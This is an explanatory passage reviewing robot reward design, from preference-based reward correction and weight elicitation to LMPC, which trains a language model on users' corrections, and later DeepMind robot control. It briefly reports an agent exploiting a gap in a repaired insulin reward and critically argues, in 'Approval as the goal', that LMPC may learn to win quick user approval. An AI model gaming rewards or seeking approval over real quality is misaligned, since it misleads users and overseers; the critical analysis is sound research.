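People can often recognize a graceful walk without being able to define it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgments to correct a written reward, r̂. Their method trains an agent on r̂, then shows a person pairs of behaviors, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, which need not be very good. The person chooses the better one in each pair. A neural network learns a correction g from these choices, the new reward is r̂ + g, and the process repeats.

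Two rules keep the correction small. Where the written reward already ranks a pair of behaviors correctly, the method is designed to leave their scores unchanged. Where the ranking is wrong, it favors lowering the score of the worse behavior rather than raising the score of the better one, on the idea that most faulty rewards give too high a score to some unforeseen behavior, such as blocking the on-ramp.

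In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes, the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every other method tested, usually with fewer comparisons. But the preferences came from a computer that knew the true reward, and none of the tasks involved a robot arm or legs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, probably because the agent had found another gap in it. The method would also make L2R's rewards harder to understand, because a user can read that the torso should be 0.65 meters high but not what a neural network has added to the score.

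*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a way to use comparisons and keep the reward readable. The designer starts with a list of goals and asks why each one matters until the answers are fundamental. "Drive smoothly", for example, leads to minimizing the passengers' discomfort. The designer then finds measurable quantities that stand for these goals and removes redundant ones. The person's choices between imagined outcomes then determine the weights.

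Suppose a reward for lifting an apple has two terms, one for speed and one for gentleness, with positive weights w₁ and w₂. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so each possible reward corresponds to a direction between 0 and 90 degrees. The person chooses between a lift that is one unit faster and a lift that is one unit gentler. Choosing the gentler one means w₂ is greater than w₁, which eliminates half the directions. If every question halves what remains, ten answers narrow the range to less than a tenth of a degree. With n terms, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n, times a logarithmic factor that depends on the required precision.

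This would let L2R's users influence its fixed weights. But Shi and Knox present only theory, without experiments, and their method assumes that people answer consistently. A single mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the correct weights. The comparisons also can't recover a goal missing from the list. If nobody thinks of gentleness at the start, no comparison will include it.

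## Training the language model on people's corrections

In L2R, a correction lasts only as long as the conversation. After one user has explained a moonwalk, GPT-4 is just as likely to get it wrong for the next user. Early instructions can also drop out of a long chat, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, trained a language model on people's corrections so that later users would have to make fewer. Jacky Liang had led *Code as Policies*, and Wenhao Yu, first author of the L2R paper, was one of the 2024 paper's four corresponding authors.

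Language Model Predictive Control (LMPC) trains the language model to predict how a teaching conversation will go, including what the user will say. The model then picks the reply that it predicts will lead to success soonest. The aim is to improve *teachability*, measured as the average number of chat turns before the robot succeeds. A chat turn is one user message plus the code the model returns.

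### Two changes to L2R

PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, replaces GPT-4 and needs one prompt instead of two. The description of the motion now appears as comments between the lines of code. The prompt also contains one or two sample chats and an instruction to rewrite the whole program after every correction.

The other change lets a program use several rewards in sequence. In one example, a two-armed robot passes an apple from one gripper to the other. The first reward brings the apple to the left gripper and raises it by 0.25 meters. Once the apple is high enough, the program switches to a reward that draws it to the right gripper and sets the reward weight for the left gripper to zero. In L2R, the user had to supply each stage, as in the demonstration with the apple and the drawer. For some robots, the model can also choose the reward weights, which L2R's engineers had fixed.

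### How people taught the robots

Thirty-five people who were neither researchers nor engineers taught the model. For each chat, the system picked a robot and a task at random, such as "Sit" or "Flip the cube upside down". The user typed an instruction, ran the resulting code in a simulator, watched the robot and typed a correction. Liang and colleagues asked users to comment on the robot's behavior, not on the code. A typical turn took just under a minute, most of which the user spent watching. The chat ended when the user marked it as a success or a failure, and seven turns without success counted as a failure.

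The experiments used five simulated robots: a robot dog, an arm on a mobile base, a pair of small arms with grippers, a pair of larger arms without hands, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. Of the 78 tasks, 51 were for training and 27 for testing. Chats with the original PaLM 2-S produced 299 successes to train on. A larger version of PaLM 2 then reworded the users' messages in five ways, leaving the robot code unchanged.

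### LMPC step by step

1. **Record the chats.** Each one becomes a sequence: the prompt, the first instruction, the first program, the first correction, the second program, and so on up to the user's verdict.
2. **Train the model to continue them.** Given the prompt and the first instruction, PaLM 2-S learns to predict the rest of a successful chat, both the programs and the user's reactions.
3. **Sample possible futures.** When a new user sends a message, the trained model writes eight different continuations of the chat so far.
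4. **Choose the shortest.** The system considers the continuations that reach an end within a length limit and picks the one with the fewest chat turns. If none reaches an end, it picks one at random.
5. **Send only the first program.** The user watches the result and responds, and the system samples eight new continuations that take the real response into account.

L2R's planner, MJPC, moves the robot in a similar cycle. It looks ahead, takes one step, then plans again. LMPC instead looks ahead with a model of the conversation, and each step is a program that sets the rewards. MJPC still plans the movements.

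Here is an invented example. A user asks the robot dog to bow, and four of the eight continuations look like this:

| First program | Predicted rest of the chat | Chat turns |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the whole torso | The user wants the head below the hips; the next program tilts the torso; success | 2 |
| Tilt the torso, head down | Success | 1 |
| Lift a front paw | The user asks for a bow, not a wave, and then for a deeper one; success | 3 |
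| Lower the torso and step in place | No end within the length limit | – |

If no other continuation is as short, the system sends the program that tilts the torso and discards everything else. If the real user then asks for straight front legs, the prediction of immediate success was wrong, but the next eight continuations start from that request.

Every training chat ended in success, so the model learned to predict only successful outcomes. The search can therefore estimate how soon a reply will lead to success, but not whether it will. Liang and colleagues also trained a version on failed chats, so that it could predict failures and avoid them. Its success rate was 14 percentage points lower on the test tasks. They suspect that too many of its sampled futures ended in failure and were useless to the search.

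The search may also contribute less than the description suggests. When the original model succeeded on a training task, it did so on the first turn 37% of the time. If the trained model's predictions followed the same pattern, about 98% of sets of eight predicted chats would contain at least one that ended immediately. The system would then usually just pick a reply it predicted would work immediately. Hard tasks would leave more room for planning. Liang and colleagues did not test the trained model without the search, so the search's contribution is unknown.

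The researchers also tested LMPC-Skip, a simpler alternative that learns to predict the final, successful program directly from the chat so far, without predicting the corrections in between. It writes one reply and does no search.

### Imitating the best teachers

Some people taught the robots better than others, and Liang and colleagues used this difference in training. They scored each user by success rate, giving more weight to difficult tasks. Success on a task that people failed 80% of the time counted eight times as much as success on one that they failed 10% of the time. They labeled chats from the top ten users, roughly a quarter of the total, "top-user", and labeled every other chat with its user's ID. After training, the model's prompt always includes the "top-user" label, whoever is typing, so the model predicts the kind of conversation that a good teacher would have.

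Although the top users supplied only about 11% of the training data, training on everyone's chats without the label lowered LMPC's success rate by 10.5 points on test tasks for the robot dog and the mobile arm. Training on only the top users' chats lowered it by 21.7 points, so the variety in the other users' chats also mattered.

The reason these users were better is less clear. GPT-4 classified their messages as kinder and less likely to contain numbers than other people's. Many of them said they started with simple instructions and added detail only when the robot got something wrong.

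### Results in simulation

After training, the same users taught the robots again without knowing which model they were talking to. Liang and colleagues also included a retrieval system, which uses the original model without further training but adds to its prompt five successful programs for similar instructions. The table shows the results on the test tasks. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of chats that succeeded after a failed first turn.

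| Model | Success rate | Success on first turn | Recovery after a failed first turn | Turns per successful chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2-S | 39.4% | 17.5% | 27% | 2.4 |
| With retrieval | 51.9% | 27.9% | 33% | 2.0 |
| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 31% | 1.6 |
| LMPC | 66.3% | 34.8% | 48% | 1.9 |

LMPC-Skip was the most likely to get a task right on the first try, but after a failed first attempt it recovered only slightly more often than the original model. LMPC recovered almost half the time. This fits how they were trained, because only LMPC learned from the corrections. Liang and colleagues suggest using LMPC-Skip for the first reply and LMPC for the rest.

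The seven-point difference between the two methods in overall success on the test tasks could easily be chance. Each model had a median of four chats per task, so there were probably only about a hundred test chats per model. On the training tasks, LMPC-Skip was ahead, at 56.0% against 51.9%. The improvement over the original model is much too large to attribute to chance. Nor does it seem to come from users getting better with practice, since their success rate with the original model hardly changed between the first and second halves of the study.

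Some of the improvement came from better programming. A language model classified the failures, and invalid code appeared in 17.4% of chats with the original model and 7.8% with LMPC. Code that didn't respond to the user's feedback also became less common, falling from 16.8% to 11.3%. LMPC seems to have learned both to write code that runs and to follow corrections.

The training also improved performance on robots that were not in the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a model on chats about the dog, the mobile arm and the pair of small arms, then tested it on the other two robots, whose prompts list different functions. Its success rate was 31.5 percentage points higher than the original model's. For LMPC-Skip, the gain was 18.6 points.

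A second round of training, which added chats with the improved models, brought no further gain. On the test tasks, LMPC's success rate fell by 1.9 points and LMPC-Skip's by 4.7.

### Approval as the goal

Yu and colleagues set the criteria for success in their tests of L2R, but in LMPC the user decides whether a task has succeeded. This helps with goals that are hard to put into words, such as a graceful walk. It also means that the model learns to win approval quickly, which is the same as doing what the user wants only if the user judges the results accurately.

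Users could judge only what they saw in the simulator. The three-fingered hand sometimes flicked objects across its workspace or juggled them into position. A user might reasonably accept this with a simulated block, but not with a glass on a real table. Users also had some reason to accept mediocre results, because they had a daily target of ten chats and a chat with this hand took about seven minutes.

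LMPC's search treats grudging and enthusiastic approval the same. It ranks a motion that the user accepts after one turn above one that takes three, even if the two extra corrections would have made the motion much better. The selection of top users has a related weakness, because their scores depend on their own verdicts. A lenient user can therefore score as well as an excellent teacher, especially by approving attempts at tasks where other people reported failure.

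The comparison shows that users were satisfied more often with LMPC, since the same people judged every model without knowing which it was. But Liang and colleagues report no independent check on those judgments. A few outside raters watching the approved motions could have shown whether the trained models did the tasks better or had just become better at producing motions that users accept.

LMPC also gives up some personalization. Liang and colleagues note that "move a bit to the left" can mean different distances to different people, and the user IDs in the training data could help a model learn these differences. But in use, the "top-user" label replaces the individual's ID, so the model can learn a new user's preferences only from the current chat.

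### From the planner to a real robot dog

Liang and colleagues kept L2R's approach for the real mobile arm. MJPC plans a motion in a simulated copy of the scene, and the arm then carries it out. The arm can't react if something moves in the meantime, but this rarely matters when opening a drawer.

A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, and MJPC needs a lot of computing power to plan at that rate. The real robot dog carries one small computer, whereas in the teaching sessions MJPC ran on machines with 128 processor cores. Even then, the simulation of the three-fingered hand ran at only 15% of real speed.

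Liang and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to imitate MJPC, which is called policy distillation. While the network controls a simulated dog, MJPC computes the action it would have taken in each situation, and the network learns to copy that action. Training only on recordings of MJPC did not work. Such recordings never show the network how to recover from its own mistakes, but Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the variety of the tasks and the random changes they made to the simulated physics.

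The network's input includes the reward's targets and weights, along with sensor readings and recent actions. It outputs joint positions 50 times a second. The language model still writes reward code, but the real robot dog uses the network instead of searching for the highest-scoring motion. The reward now serves as a command, and the network reliably produces the requested motion only if its training included similar rewards.

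Hopping while turning fell outside that range. Users taught it to the simulated dog every time, but the real one often tripped after a few hops and succeeded in one of four trials. The arm's success rate at knocking over a Coke can was 100% in simulation and 20% in reality. The simulated can fell over at a gentler push. In both cases, users had approved this kind of reward based on its effect in the simulator.

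Across eight real-world tasks, the average success rate rose from 53.8% with the original model to 75% with LMPC. The paper's main table shows gains on only three tasks (hopping, trotting and pushing a can), although the paper describes an improvement on all eight. An appendix table gives slightly different figures for hopping and the high-five, and by those figures four tasks improved. Each task had four or five trials, so the gain for pushing the can was one extra success. The average number of turns did not change.

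### Planning directly on real legs

A year later, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, ran MJPC on real legged robots without distilling it first. Three of the six people who wrote *Predictive Sampling* took part. The team used iLQR, a close relative of the iLQG method that L2R used for its simulated dog. A desktop computer with 20 cores updated the plan about 50 times a second, looking 0.35 seconds ahead. Between updates, a simple correction rule adjusted the joint targets about 300 times a second.

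With this setup, a four-legged robot walked on its hind legs and, in another demonstration, moved into a handstand. A human-sized robot trotted in place, although for that test the researchers switched off its upper-body joints in the planner and ignored most possible collisions. They mainly present demonstrations and give no success rates for these tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier planner based on random sampling could make a real four-legged robot walk but failed when the robot had to balance on two legs.

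The costs in these experiments have the same form as L2R's rewards, with the sign reversed. They also cover effort, balance, keeping the joints near a normal posture, and other things that L2R's rewards for the dog left out. The user can change targets and weights while the real robot moves. Zhang and colleagues had people set these numbers, though a language model could presumably do it.

The robots also depended on motion-capture cameras to track their position, so they couldn't leave the laboratory. iLQR works best when the cost function specifies which feet should touch the ground and when. Zhang and colleagues consider sampling more promising for tasks that combine walking with handling objects.

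### What DeepMind's robots do now

Google DeepMind's newer robots rely mainly on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) also describes controlling a robot with a general Gemini 2.0 model, which either writes code or follows a few examples in its prompt.

In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduced a system in which a reasoning model breaks a task into steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model carries out the movements. Yu and Jacky Liang are on the team, and Carolina Parada directed the program that produced LMPC. In November, Parada (2026) announced a newer version of the action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

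Some of these robots still have a separate controller below the large model. In *CLIFT* (2026), a version of Gemini Robotics running on a humanoid robot outputs target angles for the robot's arms and hands, plus a walking speed and direction. A controller trained by reinforcement learning turns these into whole-body movements and keeps the robot balanced. This resembles the setup on LMPC's real robot dog, except that the large model outputs the targets directly instead of writing reward code. The model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and the robot carries out all of it before the model plans again.

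This removes the reward formula that L2R let users inspect. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page, the robot can explain its approach as it works, and people can redirect it in everyday language. But an explanation in words may leave out something that affects the movement, whereas an L2R reward is the exact quantity the planner tries to maximize.

The reasoning model can also request human help. Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether the model can identify if a task is possible and whether it requests human intervention when it is uncertain. LMPC could reply only with code, so it had to guess what an unclear instruction meant, and the user could correct it only afterward.
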